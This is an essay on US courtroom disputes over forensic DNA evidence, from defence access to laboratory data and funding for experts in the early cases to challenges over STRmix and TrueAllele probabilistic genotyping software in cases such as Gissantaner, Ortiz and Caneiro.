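Some courts saw the danger. In *Cobey v. State*, the Maryland court said that it was not making DNA evidence admissible "willy-nilly", and the Minnesota judges quoted this warning.

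Precedent also changes what each side has to spend. The National Research Council's 1996 panel noted that once earlier cases had established a method, the prosecution could call a technician who could apply the formula instead of a specialist in statistics. The defence could expose the limits of the technician's knowledge in cross-examination. Many courts also took "judicial notice" of the science behind DNA typing, accepting it without proof. This saves time and makes sense for the basic biology, which nobody disputed. However, a defendant with a new objection to a database or a matching rule has to find and pay for a specialist, while the prosecution can rely on a technician and an old ruling.

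### Trade secrets and the *Schwartz* decision

Cellmark and Lifecodes developed their tests privately, and at first outsiders could see their written procedures only if a court ordered it. When defence lawyers asked for more, the laboratories often replied that the information was a trade secret.

Thompson and Simon Ford pointed out in 1989 that this reply conflicted with the laboratories' case for admission. The Frye test required a laboratory to show that scientists generally accepted its procedures. Scientists could not have accepted procedures that contained something unknown outside the laboratory, which is what a laboratory had to show to claim a trade secret.

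The two claims can both be true, for example if a company keeps the recipe for a chemical secret but lets other scientists test whether it works. But the disputes were largely about how the laboratories declared matches and calculated frequencies, and outsiders can't check those without the rules and the data.

*Schwartz* concerned the fatal stabbing of Carrie Coonrod in Minneapolis in May 1988. Police found bloodstained jeans at Thomas Schwartz's home and a bloodstained shirt near the scene. Cellmark reported that the shirt carried Coonrod's DNA pattern, which it expected to find in about 1 in 33 billion Caucasians. It said it could reach no definitive conclusion about the jeans. The bands did not meet its own criteria for a match, but it still gave its opinion that the blood was Coonrod's.

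Cellmark gave the defence its written protocol, its notes on the case, the films and its frequency tables. It refused to give more details of its methods or its population database. The defence could therefore examine the bands and repeat the multiplication, but could not check whether the frequencies in the tables were right.

The Supreme Court of Minnesota thought that a defendant should ideally receive some of the sample and repeat the test. But the first test often uses up the whole sample, so an independent expert may have only the laboratory's data to check. The court held that withholding that data could violate the defendant's right to a fair trial. If a company was worried about trade secrets, the judge should consider reviewing the material privately or restricting its use before refusing disclosure.

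The court also considered whether Cellmark had met scientific standards. Robin Cotton, the company's research director, conceded that the FBI would probably not consider Cellmark's results ready for court, because the company had not formally validated its method or published its studies in peer-reviewed journals. The judges ruled that DNA typing was generally accepted but that Cellmark's results in this case were inadmissible. The admission of future results would depend on whether the laboratory had followed appropriate standards and made its data available.

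The defence won more on access to data than on DNA evidence itself. Minnesota's legislature had already passed a law, effective that August, admitting DNA evidence without requiring general acceptance. According to the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 1989 Supplement* (1989), another new provision admitted the population statistics that the state's highest court had been keeping from juries. But the court had based access to the data on the constitutional right to a fair trial, which an ordinary statute cannot take away.

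In a later Minnesota case, the two sides argued over whether the defence could have an anonymized copy of the offender database that the state had searched to find the suspect. Prosecutors said in a brief posted on the National Institute of Justice's website that they had handed over the population database long before.

### Getting the FBI's data

In Iowa, also in late 1989, defence lawyers in *State v. Smith* asked for the results of the FBI's internal proficiency tests. James Kearney, who ran the bureau's forensic research centre, flew to Des Moines to oppose the request. He testified that laboratories would stop doing meaningful tests of themselves if lawyers could use the results "to pistol-whip us". The judge ordered disclosure anyway, becoming the first in the United States to do so.

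A few months later, the defendants in *Yee* asked for much more. The FBI had compared the blood of one of them, John Ray Bonds, with blood found in Steven Yee's car and in the murder victim's van. The defence wanted four kinds of material:

- the research behind the FBI's matching rule;
- studies of how heat, dirt and other "environmental insults" affected the test;
- the population data behind the frequency estimates;
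- the results of proficiency tests.

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 entitled defendants to documents material to preparing their defence or that the government intended to use as evidence at trial. At first, neither side thought the rule covered this request, because the material was not about the defendants' own samples. In *United States v. Yee* (1990), Magistrate James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio decided that it did. He reasoned that the government's experts would have to rely on this research to explain why the match meant anything, so it was part of the government's evidence. He drew on earlier cases about computers, including one from 1970 in which an appeal court called it "quite incomprehensible" that prosecutors would present a computer's results without giving the defence the program.

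Carr also said the request mattered more than it would for an older technique, because hardly anyone outside the FBI had repeated the work on its DNA test and published criticisms. Independent scientists had usually done this for other new methods by the time judges considered them. Without that scrutiny, the court would have to use the legal process as "a surrogate for scientific procedure".

Carr thought the main question was when the defence would get the material, since much of it would come out as the FBI's scientists testified. If it came out only then, the hearing would have to stop repeatedly while the defence experts caught up. The defendants had already been in jail for nearly a year, and Carr, who described himself as untutored in science, doubted that he could follow the argument in fragments. He therefore ordered disclosure before the hearing.

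This is how the defence experts learned about the mismatched trainees and the missing records. Peter D'Eustachio, a molecular biologist at New York University, compared two of the FBI's manuscripts with the laboratory notebooks and films behind them. He found "no scientific basis for their conclusions" and reported that many key experiments were badly designed and that important controls had failed or were missing. Paul Hagerman of the University of Colorado examined ethidium bromide, a dye the FBI added to its gels. He concluded that it could shift the bands unpredictably and that the FBI's match window was too wide. Daniel Hartl thought the window should be about half as wide.

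These experts worked for the defence, and the FBI's scientists disputed some of their findings. But the defence experts could now argue about particular experiments instead of speculating about what the FBI had done. The court still admitted the evidence, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in 1993. The disclosure probably helped other defendants more than these, because defence lawyers raised the same issues in later hearings, successfully in *People v. Halik*.

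The disclosed papers also included an April 1990 memorandum from the FBI's lawyers to the head of its laboratory. According to Thompson, the papers show that the bureau had considered destroying its proficiency data rather than give them to defence lawyers. He doesn't say that it did. Still, the memorandum is a good reason for a judge to order a laboratory to preserve its records as soon as a dispute begins.

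### Data that experts could see but not discuss

Even when courts ordered disclosure, they often issued protective orders restricting what the defence could do with the material. Some of these orders covered much more than commercial secrets. Thompson describes orders that barred experts from discussing data with anyone outside the case or mentioning them in publications, lectures or even conversations about DNA testing. He cites as an example the order covering DNA typing material in a Missouri case, *State v. Ferguson*.

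Kenneth Kidd had been testifying since 1988 that allele frequencies varied little between ethnic subgroups, but he refused to share some of the underlying data. The defence in *Yee* obtained the data under an order that stopped its experts from discussing them outside the courtroom. An expert in Ohio who found a problem in the data therefore couldn't warn a defence lawyer in California who was about to cross-examine Kidd. Lewontin and Hartl could publicly point out the large differences between the Karitiana and the Surui only after Kidd published his analysis and released the data in 1991.

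The FBI also tried to control what critics published. Seymour Geisser, a Minneapolis statistician, wanted to publish an analysis of the FBI's database. The bureau would allow this only if its scientist Bruce Budowle became a co-author and had the final say over the article, which would have let Budowle remove any criticism of his own work. Laurence Mueller got the same offer. Geisser and Mueller both refused and could not publish the data.

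An article by Budowle and his colleagues cited their own unpublished data on ethnic subgroups. When defence lawyers asked for these data, the FBI replied that the article was wrong and that the data belonged to someone else, so it could not hand them over. In 1993, the bureau published four volumes of population data, more than three years after it had first refused to share data it was relying on in court.

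A laboratory could also agree to a request but charge for it. In a Louisiana paternity suit, *Rodick v. Cazale*, a commercial laboratory estimated that producing information about the studies validating its procedures would cost $684,925. After a long hearing in 1991, the judge found that the laboratory's response "lacked credibility" and that it was trying to charge for information that did not exist. Few defendants could have paid this bill or afforded a hearing to challenge it. In several early criminal cases, defence lawyers spent more time and money trying to get information than arguing about the science.

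### The laboratories' reasons

Some of this resistance was reasonable. Scientists who have spent years collecting data normally expect to be the first to analyse and publish them. Budowle said in an affidavit that outside researchers were afraid to work with the FBI because a court might force it to disclose their unfinished results. Some defence lawyers asked for far more than they needed, in the hope of getting something. Databases also contain personal information, although a laboratory can usually remove the names.

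Kearney's argument in Iowa also needs an answer, because a laboratory whose internal tests can all be used against it in court has a reason to test itself less often or make the tests easier. Keeping the results secret protects the laboratory from embarrassment but leaves the jury without evidence of how often the laboratory makes mistakes. It seems better to require regular tests by outsiders, as the 1992 panel recommended, because then the laboratory cannot avoid embarrassment by not testing.

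The argument for withholding data until publication is weaker once a scientist testifies about the data. Kidd could keep his data private until he finished his article, but a court that heard his conclusions needed a way to check them. The 1992 panel wanted protective orders used only to hide people's identities, and wrote that evidence not ready for other scientists to examine was "not yet ready for court". Its successor agreed that there was no strictly scientific reason to withhold information from the other side.

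Neither panel could change the rules on disclosure, which varied from state to state. Virginia's rules excluded the work notes behind a scientific report. In some places the defence was entitled only to written reports, so an examiner who reported a finding orally did not have to disclose any records of it. In *Hicks v. State*, a Texas death penalty case, the prosecutor initially gave the defence only his own summary of the laboratory report, and Thompson says the summary was wrong.

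### Who pays for the expert

Data are little use to a defendant who cannot pay someone to interpret them. The main Supreme Court decision on this is *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985). Glen Ake faced the death penalty for killing a couple. His only defence was insanity, but he could not afford a psychiatrist and the trial court refused to provide one. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that when a defendant shows that his sanity is likely to be a significant issue, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist who will examine him and help prepare his defence.

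The decision concerned psychiatrists, and lower courts disagreed about how far it covered other experts. It also did not entitle the defendant to an expert of his choice. Later in 1985, in *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, the Court upheld a refusal to fund fingerprint and ballistics experts because the defendant had offered little beyond "undeveloped assertions" that they would help. This makes it hard for a lawyer who doesn't understand a DNA test to get funding for an expert, because the lawyer may need expert help to explain why one is necessary.

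A defendant may need more than one expert because, as the 1996 panel noted, someone qualified to discuss laboratory work might not be qualified to discuss population genetics. Almost any competent psychiatrist could have served as the expert in *Ake*, but around 1989 very few scientists outside the laboratories understood forensic DNA testing.

A defendant can also end up without an adequate expert because his lawyer misunderstands the funding rules. At his 1986 murder trial in Alabama, Anthony Ray Hinton needed a firearms expert to dispute the claim that bullets had come from his mother's revolver. His lawyer wrongly believed the state would pay no more than $1,000, and hired the only person he could find for that price, whom he considered inadequate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this mistake fell below the standard the Constitution requires of a lawyer. Hinton left prison in 2015,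 after almost thirty years.

Money remains a problem even where the right to an expert is clear. Over 90% of defendants in federal criminal cases have court-appointed lawyers, according to the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts. Public defenders' offices take about 60% of the publicly funded cases, and private lawyers take the rest. The fund that pays these private lawyers and their experts ran out on July 3, 2025, after Congress gave it $130 million less than the judiciary had requested (Fortune, 2025). The lawyers and experts then went unpaid for more than four months, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Statement Respecting Funding of Federal Defender and Criminal Justice Act Services*.

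Even if a lawyer can wait to be paid, an expert can turn down the work. In a New Mexico drug case reported by CBS News, the defence asked to postpone the trial, saying that experts and investigators were refusing court-appointed cases. Bloomberg Government's *Court Experts Strained by US Funding Lapse Caused by Shutdown* reports that defence lawyers had mixed success when they asked judges to pause or dismiss cases for this reason. These accounts cover only federal courts, and state courts have separate budgets.

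Judges can also appoint a neutral expert, as they did in *Yee* and *Porter*, but surveys found that such appointments were rare. The 1996 panel thought this could work well for general questions, such as how the test works or what the scientific literature shows. It also recognized that a court might prefer the parties' own experts for disputes about a particular sample, such as where a band lies. A neutral expert who explains the method well may have no reason to search the laboratory's notes for mistakes.

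Many lawyers never ask for those notes. Thompson, Ford and colleagues write in *Evaluating Forensic DNA Evidence*, a guide for defence lawyers from about 2003, that DNA analysts reported receiving requests for data in only 10–15% of the cases in which their tests incriminated a suspect. This figure is the analysts' impression rather than a count, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the defence would not have seen the data behind most of these tests.

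In one case in the guide, a laboratory reported that saliva on a woman's breast matched the defendant at several loci. By then laboratories used newer tests that displayed alleles as peaks on a graph. The graph for the saliva had two extra peaks that the laboratory had left out of its report. One of them could have meant that the saliva came from someone with an allele the defendant did not have. The peaks might have been artefacts, but a lawyer who read only the report would not have known to ask about them.

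### The Simpson defence

O.J. Simpson had resources that most defendants lacked. The former football star went on trial in Los Angeles in 1995 for murdering his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. His defence reportedly cost several million dollars. Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, the lawyers from *Castro*, led the work on the DNA evidence, and Thompson was also on the team.

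O. J. Simpson's lawyers dropped their general challenge to the admissibility of the DNA evidence before the trial and concentrated on how the police had collected and handled the blood. John Gerdes, a microbiologist, studied the Los Angeles police laboratory's records and testified that it had a chronic contamination problem. Peter Neufeld, one of Simpson's lawyers, cross-examined Bruce Weir, the prosecution's statistician, and got him to admit a mistake in his statistics for some mixed stains. The mistake had made the evidence look stronger than it was. Few other defendants had lawyers who could have found an error in the calculations of one of the country's leading experts.

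The jury acquitted Simpson after deliberating for less than four hours. It is hard to know how much the DNA challenge contributed, because jurors also heard that a detective who had found important evidence had lied under oath about using racist language. In 1997 a civil jury, applying a lower standard of proof, found Simpson liable for the deaths. A well-funded defence can expose bad laboratory work, but it can also persuade a jury to doubt good evidence. Courts accept that risk when they let both sides call experts, but it is unfair that so few defendants can test the evidence this thoroughly.

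### Whether a few strong defences protect everyone

Perhaps most defendants don't need such a defence. If a few good lawyers force a laboratory to correct its methods, everyone it tests afterwards benefits, including those who couldn't have paid for the challenge. This happened to some extent. After *Castro*, Lifecodes stopped using bins that were too narrow, and the FBI eventually published its population data.

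Later comparisons with other forensic methods also partly support this argument. The 1996 panel observed that courts had demanded a more convincing account of how well DNA could distinguish people than they had for any other common forensic technique. In 2009, the National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* concluded that standard DNA analysis was the only forensic method scientists had rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular source consistently and with a high degree of certainty, although courts had admitted fingerprints and bite marks for decades with much less opposition.

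But the fight was probably not the only reason. DNA typing came out of academic biology, so university scientists were able to criticize it, while bite mark analysis had no comparable group of critics. The National Academies also found the adversary process inadequate to correct the weaknesses of forensic science in general.

Better methods do not guarantee careful work in each case. Josiah Sutton was tried in Houston a decade after *Castro* and four years after Simpson's trial, and no earlier successful challenge to bins or databases could have revealed the laboratory's mistake in his case. Protective orders also limited how much one defendant could gain from another's victory, because experts who had seen the data could not always share what they had learned.

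Defendants who had already been convicted benefited least. Appeal courts generally refuse to consider an objection that the lawyer did not raise properly, which is how Timothy Spencer, the defendant in the Virginia case, lost the chance to argue about the laboratory's protocol. Virginia executed him in April 1994, six months before Lander and Budowle declared the dispute over. After a first appeal, a prisoner usually has no constitutional right to a free lawyer or geneticist. To reopen the case, he generally needs new evidence that casts doubt on the verdict, and showing that a match probability was a hundred times too small will rarely do that.

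Some states later made it easier to challenge a conviction with scientific evidence. In 2013, Texas passed a law that lets prisoners do so if the relevant evidence was not available at their trial or contradicts evidence the prosecution relied on. By then, someone convicted in one of the first DNA trials could have spent twenty-five years in prison.

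## The second dispute, over software that interprets DNA mixtures

In the 1990s, a laboratory needed thousands of cells to make a DNA profile, usually from a visible stain of blood or semen. It can now use the few skin cells that someone leaves on a trigger or a door handle. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this sensitivity caused new problems. People constantly shed DNA and pick up other people's, so the test often finds several people's DNA in one sample. Different laboratories get the same answer from a good sample of one person's DNA, but several comparisons over the past two decades have found that their interpretations of the same mixture can vary widely.

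### How the software works

Current tests show alleles as peaks on a graph, normally no more than two per person at each locus, so six peaks at one locus suggest at least three people. But the graph does not show which peak came from whom, and two people who share an allele produce one merged peak. When there is very little DNA, the copying process can miss an allele (drop-out). A stray fragment of DNA can add an allele that none of the contributors has (drop-in), and copying produces small false peaks next to real ones (stutter).

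Orrick, the federal judge in *United States v. Williams* (2019), notes that older methods excluded a suspect if even one of his alleles was missing from the sample. Probabilistic genotyping software instead allows for the chance that an allele dropped out. The two programs that appear most often in this dispute are STRmix, developed by government scientists in New Zealand and Australia, and TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics.

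Judge Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, gives a detailed account of STRmix. The analyst enters the positions and heights of the peaks and the number of people assumed to have contributed. The program starts with a random guess at those people's profiles and at how much DNA each of them left. It works out what peaks this would produce and compares them with the real ones. Then it changes the guess slightly, over and over, and tends to keep the changes that improve the fit. After 100,000 accepted steps it has usually found the better explanations, and it begins to record how much time it spends on each. (Statisticians call this method Markov chain Monte Carlo.)

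STRmix runs eight of these searches at once. John Buckleton, one of its developers, testified that all eight reach similar results about 90% of the time. When they do not, the analyst can tell from a diagnostic number.

The program then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed peaks if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by their probability if he did not. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that he contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

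### How assumptions change the ratio

Suppose that a stain shows two peaks at one locus, A and B. The suspect has both alleles, and each has a frequency of 10%. If only one person left the stain and the test works perfectly, the suspect's DNA would certainly produce these peaks, while a stranger's would produce them with a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. The likelihood ratio is

1 / 0.02 = 50,

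which is the random match probability turned upside down.

Now assume that two people left the same stain. If the suspect was one of them, the other person can have only A and B alleles. Each of that person's two alleles has a 20% chance of being A or B, so the probability is 0.2² = 0.04. If two strangers left the stain, all four of their alleles must be A or B. The probability of this is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, minus the 0.0002 chance that all four are the same. The ratio is now

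0.04 / 0.0014 ≈ 29.

The peaks are the same, and only the assumed number of contributors has changed. Over ten loci like this one, the second assumption makes the overall ratio about 270 times smaller.

Assumptions about missing alleles can even change which side the evidence favours. Suppose that a faint stain from one person shows only peak A, and the suspect has A and B. Let d be the chance that any one allele drops out. If the suspect left the stain, B dropped out and A did not, which has a probability of d(1 − d). A stranger could produce the same result by having two copies of A, at least one of which shows up, or by having one A and some other allele that dropped out. The ratio is

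d(1 − d) / [0.01(1 − d²) + 0.18d(1 − d)].

If d is 20%, the ratio is 4.2, which supports the prosecution, but if d is 1%, it is 0.84, which slightly favours the defence. Multiplied across three such loci, the ratios become 72 and 0.59. Real programs estimate the chance of drop-out from the peak heights and the laboratory's tests of known samples, but they still need a model of how drop-out is related to peak heights.

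### No true ratio to check against

The random match probability in the first dispute estimated a fact. With enough time and money, someone could have profiled everyone in the country and counted the matches. By contrast, Butler and colleagues write that analysts assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that no sample has a single true ratio. Two competent experts can start from different reasonable assumptions and get different numbers.

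Researchers can measure how often a program's results are misleading. They mix DNA from known people, run the program, and count how often it gives a ratio above 1 for someone who did not contribute or below 1 for someone who did. Lemieux cites a 2021 study in which the first kind of error occurred in 1.35% of comparisons and the second in 2.07%. The first error rate rose to 2.76% for mixtures of four people. In the FBI's tests of STRmix, the program wrongly supported including a non-contributor 0.1% of the time, but 1.7% of the time when the analyst assumed one contributor too many.

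A ratio of 2 and a ratio of 2 billion count as the same mistake in these rates, although the second would do far more harm in court. Developers therefore prefer to measure how often non-contributors get a ratio above a given value. Michael Coble, a forensic scientist who testified for the prosecution in *Caneiro*, said that about 1 in x non-contributors will get a ratio greater than x. In a declaration defending TrueAllele in a Washington murder case, Cybergenetics (2023) included a mathematical proof that strong ratios must have small error rates.

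The usual argument starts with all the possible results for which the program gives a ratio of at least 1,000. Each of these results is at least 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as it is if he did not. Their probabilities add up to no more than 1 if he contributed, so they add up to no more than 1/1,000 if he did not.

The argument is correct, but it assumes that the program's probabilities are right. If the analyst enters the wrong number of contributors, or the program models drop-out poorly, the guarantee no longer holds. Very large ratios are also hard to test directly. City of San Diego (2016) describes how the city's police laboratory tested STRmix on five-person mixtures with a database of 10,000 random profiles. Comparing every profile with 100 mixtures would have given only a million comparisons, far too few to test a ratio of several hundred million.

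### How far the testing went

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published the review of forensic science that Eric Lander had been working on. PCAST considered the software a major improvement on an analyst's unaided judgement, but found that published evidence supported it only within narrow limits. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* quotes these limits: the finding applied only to "some programs", and only to mixtures with no more than three contributors in which the minor contributor accounted for at least 20% of the intact DNA.

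In comments posted by STRmix, the developers questioned the scientific basis for this limit because they thought the existing literature already went beyond it. PCAST (2017) responded to its critics in an addendum that advised judges to check whether published studies covered samples like the one in the case, including the number of contributors and the suspect's share of the DNA.

STRmix's developers also tried to supply the missing evidence. In 2018 they published the combined results of tests by 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. They examined every case where a non-contributor got a ratio above 10,000, and found that the person happened to share many alleles with the mixture. They called these high ratios correct, which is true in the sense that no program can distinguish two people whose DNA produces the same peaks. But a defendant in this position is still innocent,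 so a court needs to know how often non-contributors get such ratios.

The same study showed how often analysts miscount the contributors. They were right for 98% of three-person mixtures, but wrong for 64% of five-person mixtures and every six-person mixture. All the errors on five- and six-person mixtures were undercounts. The program may work well when given the right number, but analysts often cannot supply it for larger mixtures.

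Critics objected that the developers had a stake in the results. *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using "inconclusive" DNA*, a 2016 Cybergenetics presentation, reported 34 validation studies of TrueAllele, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) examined eight TrueAllele studies listed by NIST. Mark Perlin, the head of Cybergenetics, co-wrote seven and is thanked in the eighth for his guidance. STRmix has had more outside testing. The FBI tested it for its own use, and Lemieux cites a 2024 study, independent of the developers, which found that using one laboratory's settings on another's samples made little difference.

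NIST had planned to use public data to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is. After a draft in 2021 and 63 sets of public comments, Butler and colleagues concluded that they could not do this for likelihood ratios in casework generally, because there is no true ratio to compare them with. They also found that the public validation data lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. Some laboratories had offered to show the team their data privately, but the team declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

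Butler and colleagues still call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, provided the laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as the one in the case. They treat reliability as a matter of degree, but a judge has to either admit a result or exclude it.

### When programs and laboratories disagree

Abebe and colleagues note that two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same DNA in a 2016 murder case in New York. Prosecutors accused Oral Hillary of strangling a twelve-year-old boy. STRmix linked Hillary to DNA from under the boy's fingernails, but TrueAllele did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result and later acquitted him. The disagreement does not show which program was right, but a jury given only one program's result would have missed the important fact that the other program's differed.

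Laboratories can also disagree about whether a sample is usable. In the Washington case, neither an analyst using STRmix nor a second laboratory that reviewed the data by hand could interpret the minor contributors to DNA from a gun and its magazine. But Cybergenetics defended the use of TrueAllele in that case.

In Los Angeles, the police laboratory found the DNA on a gun too complex to interpret. According to Cybergenetics' *United States v Travion Anderson*, TrueAllele gave a ratio of about 1 in 4,000 for the defendant, which is evidence that his DNA was not in the mixture. A company analyst told the jury this in May 2025, and they found Anderson guilty the next day. The verdict was not necessarily a mistake, because police said they had seen him hide the gun, and someone can handle an object without leaving detectable DNA.

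The opposite problem is more common in these cases. A high ratio supports the claim that someone's DNA is on a gun, but it does not show how the DNA got there. The person could have shaken hands with someone who then touched the gun.

### *Gissantaner* and the return of *Yee*

Daniel Gissantaner, whose criminal record barred him from having a gun, was charged after police found one in his Michigan house. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million for his DNA on the gun. The program attributed about 7% of the mixture to him, well below PCAST's 20% minimum.

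In 2019 Judge Janet Neff excluded the result. According to the Grits for Breakfast blog post *Digesting new Daubert opinion on DNA* (2019), the PCAST report was the evidence that most persuaded her. Neff had also remarked that no two STRmix analyses give exactly the same result, although this was not among her final reasons. The variation is a weak objection by itself, since another federal court found it very small.

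A federal appeals court reversed her decision in March 2021, holding in *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021) that she had abused her discretion. The court found that scientists had tested STRmix, published research on it and generally accepted it. It called arguments about whether the testing was adequate "grist for adversarial examination, not grounds for exclusion". The court drew on its own 1993 decision upholding the convictions in *Yee*, where the trial court had admitted the FBI's results despite the poor quality of the bureau's work.

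The evidence for STRmix in 2021 was much better than for the FBI's match window in 1990. But the court used the same reasoning, which leaves the jury to decide whether good results on other mixtures justify trusting the program on this one. The result is easy to misunderstand. The summary published with the opinion describes the ratio as a "profile match" of 1 in 49 million, as if STRmix had calculated a random match probability.

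### *Ortiz* and the sixth contributor

In January 2020, San Diego police stopped a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people and found a handgun. An analyst at the police laboratory concluded that the gun had DNA from five people on it. STRmix calculated that the observed DNA was 542 million times as likely if Ortiz had contributed as if he had not. The defence argued that the mixture probably contained DNA from six or more people, and that the laboratory had never tested STRmix on such a mixture. It did not challenge the program in general.

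Curiel (2024), in *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, excluded the evidence after three days of hearings. The defence expert, Dan Krane, had found twelve peaks at several loci, which means at least six people. The analyst thought two of the peaks were false. But two of the passengers were a mother and daughter, who must share an allele at every locus, barring a mutation. A shared allele appears as one peak, so even ten peaks could represent eleven alleles. Nobody had told the analyst about the mother and daughter. The sample was also small, and he had run it three times, using about 15% of the DNA each time, so some alleles might have gone undetected.

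The laboratory's rule was to use STRmix only for mixtures of five people or fewer. But in a study of simulated mixtures, 86% of those with six contributors looked as if they had five or fewer. A laboratory that relies on counting peaks would therefore use STRmix on most six-person mixtures, despite the rule.

Curiel also thought the studies of miscounting suggested "overwhelmingly" that the analyst had undercounted, which goes a little too far. The studies show how often analysts mistake six people for five, but the chance that a mixture labelled as five people really contains six also depends on how common six-person mixtures are in casework. The twelve peaks and the related passengers were stronger evidence because they concerned this sample.

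As a fallback, the government argued that the number of contributors hardly mattered, because undercounting tends to make STRmix miss true contributors rather than implicate innocent people. But the studies it cited had not tested miscounts of six-person mixtures. In the small example above, assuming too few contributors raised the ratio. In *Williams*, the ratio fell substantially when the laboratory assumed five people instead of four. In the San Diego laboratory's tests, undercounting produced some false inclusions, with ratios of up to 539.

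A ratio of 539 is far below 542 million, so Ortiz's DNA may well have been on the gun. But the prosecution had to show that the method was reliable for this mixture, and the laboratory's own policy was to reject any sample it believed had six contributors.

Curiel cited *Castro* in support of checking how the laboratory had carried out the test in the case before him.

### *Pickett* and the source code

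*Pickett*, a New Jersey appeal decided in 2021, concerned access to TrueAllele's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted an expert to examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence. Cybergenetics, like the DNA companies of the 1980s, said the code was a trade secret. The prosecution pointed out that other courts had already admitted TrueAllele's results.

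The court ordered access under a protective order. According to Lemieux, the court called the earlier rulings a "house of cards" because none had dealt with Pickett's concerns and only one was a published precedent. The court did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable, but Pickett had a right to investigate that question even though other defendants had lost.

The following year, another New Jersey appeal court reversed a conviction that relied partly on a program developed by New York City's laboratory. Midpage's *State of New Jersey v. Rochat*, a summary of the decision, reports that the state had failed to show that the program was generally accepted. New York had used it in over 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017.

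Programming mistakes were a reasonable worry. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected the ratios in 60 criminal cases. Buckleton later testified in *Caneiro* that the errors found in STRmix had been minor and that he knew of none that had affected a criminal proceeding. The developers publish a list of these errors. An error that changes a ratio from 50 billion to 40 billion would probably not change a verdict, but someone has to find an error before anyone can tell whether it is minor.

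The *Caneiro* case tested how much a code review could achieve. Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering four members of his family in New Jersey in 2018, and his lawyers challenged STRmix in March 2022. That November, the defence expert Nathan Adams spent three days examining the code but could not get the program to run. Judge Lemieux criticized him for not asking the developers for more help. A second expert reviewed a later version, asked for help and received it. He thought the code was professional, but he had not been looking for bugs.

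By then the state had used that later version on two of the samples. The trial court refused to delay the hearing, but New Jersey's supreme court ordered that the hearing cover both versions. Lemieux admitted the evidence in March 2025, three years after the defence first objected.

He found that every known error in STRmix had been discovered by using the program, not by reading its code. Steven Myers, a scientist at California's justice department, found three of them by redoing the program's calculations in a spreadsheet. This is good evidence that testing matters, but it does not show that code review is useless, especially since one of the main reviewers could not run the program.

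The defence also argued that STRmix should meet the strict standards for independent checking that apply to software in aircraft and medical devices. Lemieux disagreed, partly because a faulty brake causes harm at once, whereas lawyers can challenge a faulty ratio in cross-examination and jurors can reject it. His argument relies heavily on jurors detecting a problem that experts have trouble finding. Curiel, however, thought that even jurors who believed the mixture had six contributors would find it hard to disregard the ratio.

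### Testing the program against the defendant's case

Abebe and colleagues agree that reading code can show whether a program follows its stated method, but not how often it gets the wrong answer. They propose that the defence should be able to run the program and choose which kinds of samples to test, such as mixtures from a particular ethnic group, and which kind of error to measure, such as how often the program includes someone who did not contribute to the mixture.

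In *Ortiz*, for example, the defence might have asked for tests on mixtures of six people, including a mother and daughter, with as little DNA as there was on the gun. An analyst would label them as five-person mixtures, and the tests would measure how often someone whose DNA was not in the mixture got a ratio above a million. If this never happened in a large number of tests, the result would help the prosecution.

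A defence expert who searches hard enough may be able to make almost any program fail, but a failure on a bizarre mixture would reveal little about an ordinary case. The test is most useful if the samples resemble the one in evidence and the expert reports all the results, including those that favour the program.

The developers have answered their critics mainly by pointing to how much testing has been done. Buckleton testified that STRmix had been through 9 billion comparisons with people known not to have contributed to the DNA mixtures. Laboratories also test the program on mixtures they have made themselves before using it in casework. This is a strong reply to the charge that nobody has tested STRmix, but it doesn't answer the objection in *Ortiz*, because another billion tests on three-person mixtures would reveal little about a six-person mixture.

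One cross-examination in *Caneiro* is a small example of what defence testing can do. Christopher Godin, a public defender who had trained on STRmix, ran the program in court while questioning Danielle Reed, an analyst at the private laboratory Bode. Reed had looked at the peaks and excluded one family member as a contributor to a sample. When Godin entered that person's profile, STRmix gave a ratio of 9,730 in favour of inclusion. Reed said she had been "freaking out" that she might have made a mistake. After a break, she explained that the laboratory had since changed its rule and would no longer exclude that person.

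The ratio was below Bode's threshold for reporting, and Lemieux still found Reed credible. But Godin had shown that the analyst's judgement and the program's output could support opposite conclusions, and reading the source code would not have revealed this.

### Lessons from the first dispute

Courts handled some things better this time. The court in *Pickett* gave the defence access to the code before the hearing, much as the magistrate in *Yee* had done with the FBI's data. In a Minnesota case, *United States v. Lewis*, the judge appointed a neutral expert, who wrote a 50-page report on STRmix. The expert found that the program seemed to work "extremely well", at least when used as it had been in the studies. The court accepted STRmix for mixtures of up to four people, which was more useful than declaring the program reliable in general.

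Adams had reviewed STRmix before, but said that earlier protective orders and confidentiality agreements prevented him from discussing his findings. Lemieux gave Adams's opinions little weight, partly because Adams could not support his hints about past flaws. Defence experts in the first dispute had worked under similar orders. A judge should not accept hints as evidence, but an order can protect a company's code without stopping an expert from reporting errors to another court.

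Proficiency tests for the people who use the software are also too easy. Butler and colleagues found that most of them use DNA from one person, or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. The likelihood ratio, like the random match probability, leaves out the chance that someone swapped or contaminated the samples.

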